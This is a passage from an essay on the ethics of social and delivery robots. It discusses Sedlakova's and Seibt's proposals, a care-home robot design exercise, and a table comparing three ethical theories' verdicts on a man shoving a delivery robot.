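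Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, makes the most direct call for a new framework, one that takes AI and robots "on their own terms" instead of measuring them against human beings. She focuses mainly on AI systems without bodies. In her view, we should judge whether an interaction supports the values of the practice it belongs to. In psychotherapy, for example, these include trust, honesty, responsibility and care. She suggests that modeling a companion machine on relations between people and animals might work better than having it imitate a therapist.

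Sedlakova also warns against treating good results as a moral justification. Studies might show that simulated empathy makes patients feel better, but they might equally show that lying is beneficial. The warning is useful to designers, and the comparison with animals may well lead them to better products. Still, she would judge those products by values that therapists already accept. She describes a continuing process in which ethicists, engineers, experts in the field and users examine one case at a time.

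### Rubbish and coffee on the same robot

Seibt has gone furthest in turning such ideas into a method. Her *Integrative Social Robotics* responds to what she calls a triple gridlock. Nobody can regulate social robots responsibly without evaluating their effects, and nobody can evaluate the effects without a good description of what happens between people and robots. But existing rules stand in the way of the long studies that such a description needs. The method has five principles:

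- **Process:** developers design interactions, and the robot is what makes these possible.
- **Quality:** experts from every relevant discipline take part from beginning to end.
- **Complexity:** the team describes each interaction from the point of view of each party and of society.
- **Context:** the team keeps adjusting the interaction to the place where it will happen.
- **Values first:** "social robots may only do what humans should but cannot do".

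The process principle reflects a philosophical view that Seibt defends in *Robophilosophy*. She thinks that performing a social action makes it real, so we cannot be treating robots only *as if* they were persons, as many people say we do and as children do with dolls. On her view, the robot simulates its part of the exchange, while the person's part is real. This fits her later work on sociomorphing, but the argument has exceptions, since actors who exchange wedding vows on stage do not get married.

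In *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, Fischer, Seibt and colleagues tried a light version of the method on SMOOTH, a project to build a robot for a Danish care home. The robot was to carry laundry and rubbish, serve drinks and guide residents to meals. Its developers had already spent 24 hours observing the home and had talked to residents and staff. They had learned, for example, that none of the residents drank water, so they gave up a plan to prevent dehydration and decided the robot should serve coffee and encourage people to sit together. They then asked experts in psychiatry, philosophy, sociology and design to discuss the robot in light of the five principles.

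The philosophers immediately noticed that residents might find it undignified to take coffee from a robot that also collected rubbish. The designer noticed that the robot would turn its back on the people it served, because the developers had put the drinks at the back. Putting them in front would have required another laser scanner, at about €5,000. The group also thought that if a robot took a resident to lunch while her neighbour walked with a nurse, she might think the staff considered her less important. They suggested telling residents that everyone would take turns.

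The values-first principle caused the most difficulty. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the planned uses appeared to break it, because the robot would do jobs that staff already did. As a possible defence, they noted that 73% of Danish municipalities reported a shortage of qualified elder-care staff, so perhaps humans "cannot", in practice, do all this work. Whether this defence is good enough depends on whether a country could hire more carers but chooses not to. Fischer and colleagues say they deliberately left the principle vague to start this debate.

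The developers also estimated that a home with 50 residents could save over a million Danish kroner a year (about €135,000) by leasing three robots and hiring one person to help them. This assumed that the same robot could do all three jobs, so the saving would be smaller if coffee and rubbish needed separate robots.

The exercise clearly raised good questions, but it is less clear how much the five principles contributed, because the project also gained new experts, who might have noticed the rubbish without the principles. The team was still working on designs and mock-ups, so the exercise gives no evidence that residents would fare better. Fischer and colleagues also admit that the principles don't rank privacy, dignity, sociability and cost when these conflict. They believe that no formula could, and that a team has to work out the ranking together in each case.

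Integrative Social Robotics makes heavy demands on designers, who must justify using a robot at all. It includes users and bystanders among the people whose views of the interaction matter, but gives them few instructions. It is a design method with one firm moral rule, which teams apply using values they already held, such as dignity and fairness.

### Whether better descriptions are enough

All these proposals improve our descriptions of what happens between people and robots, which a defender of existing theories can welcome. When doctors learned that unwashed hands spread germs, they did not need a new ethics, because their existing duty not to harm patients already required them to wash their hands once they knew this. Similarly, a consequentialist who learns that workers keep pace with a robotic arm will count any injuries that result, and someone who believes in duties will say that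 the employer must warn the workers. On this view, an existing theory fails only if it gives the wrong verdict, or none, after we have described the case properly.

The best reply is that a theory also shapes what we notice. Someone who thinks of ethics as a set of rules for individuals may never ask how a robot's position in a room affects a family, and so may never describe the situation properly. This is a good reason to supplement the older theories, and Colombetti and Torrance offered their approach as a supplement. It gives little reason to replace them, because people can learn to ask better questions without giving up their principles.

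Copyable machines might pose a deeper problem. If a robot could suffer and its owner made a thousand copies, a utilitarian would have to decide whether to count a thousand victims or one, and a theory that gives every person a vote would have to decide whether each copy gets one. Existing theories may have no settled answer. But the same problem would arise for software that never interacted with anyone, so it doesn't support a framework based on embodied interaction.

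### The shove under three theories

The table compares the verdicts of three theories on several versions of the case in which a man pushed a delivery robot off the kerb. Here, "duty ethics" means a theory on which people have rights, including property rights, and "consequentialism" means judging each act by its actual results.

| Version of the shove | Rites | Duty ethics | Consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
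| He is irritated, and dinner arrives late | Wrong, because he breaks the custom of giving way | Wrong, because he interferes with someone's property | Wrong, if the trouble outweighs his relief |
| He stops the robot from hitting a child | Permissible | Permissible, though he may owe the owner for damage | Right |
| Nobody sees it, and it has no bad effects | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| He films it, and the city then bans a dangerous model | Probably wrong, since there are proper ways to object | Wrong, unless the danger justifies breaking the law | Possibly right |
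| The robot is his own, he is alone, and it has no bad effects | Wrong, if the robot has a part in any rite | Wrongs nobody else | Not wrong |

The theories agree about the two most ordinary versions. When consequentialism and duty ethics disagree, the reasons are familiar and have nothing to do with robots. They would disagree in the same way about someone who secretly borrowed a neighbour's bicycle and returned it undamaged, or who slashed the tyres of a dangerous bus to get it off the road. A consequentialist who judges acts by the rules that would work best for everyone would also condemn the shove that nobody sees, since a rule against pushing other people's robots is a good one.

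The Confucian verdicts in the table depend on the assumption that there are rites for sharing a pavement. Giving way to someone in the street looks like a rite, since both sides have a part to play and it shows respect. But the man and the robot are strangers, and Kim and Strudler say that outside teams and families we should fall back on rights. On their account robots have no rights, so only those of the owner and the customer would remain, and the verdict would be the same as in duty ethics.

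Rites make more difference after the shove. In duty ethics, the man owes the owner, and perhaps the customer, an apology. If there are rites for using the pavement, anyone who uses it has the same standing to tell him off. Gonzalez, who set a fallen robot upright in Los Angeles, would have been doing his part as a fellow user of the pavement. A consequentialist would praise him if his help did good, and would think it wasted if the company had already sent someone.

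The man's behaviour is wrong under rites but not under either of the other theories, as defined here, only when he is alone with his own robot. Even then, a follower of Kant could condemn him for failing in a duty to himself, and Sparrow could call him cruel if he enjoyed imagining a victim. Kim and Strudler's own explanation, that we degrade ourselves by such behaviour, is close to both criticisms.

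The theories would differ much more if delivery robots could feel pain. A consequentialist would add the robot's pain to the other harms of the shove. Duty ethicists would have a strong case for giving the robot a right not to be hurt, and the man would then have wronged it as well as its owner. Kim and Strudler would still give it a role and no rights. They could condemn the man, but the robot would have no more of a complaint against him than any bystander.
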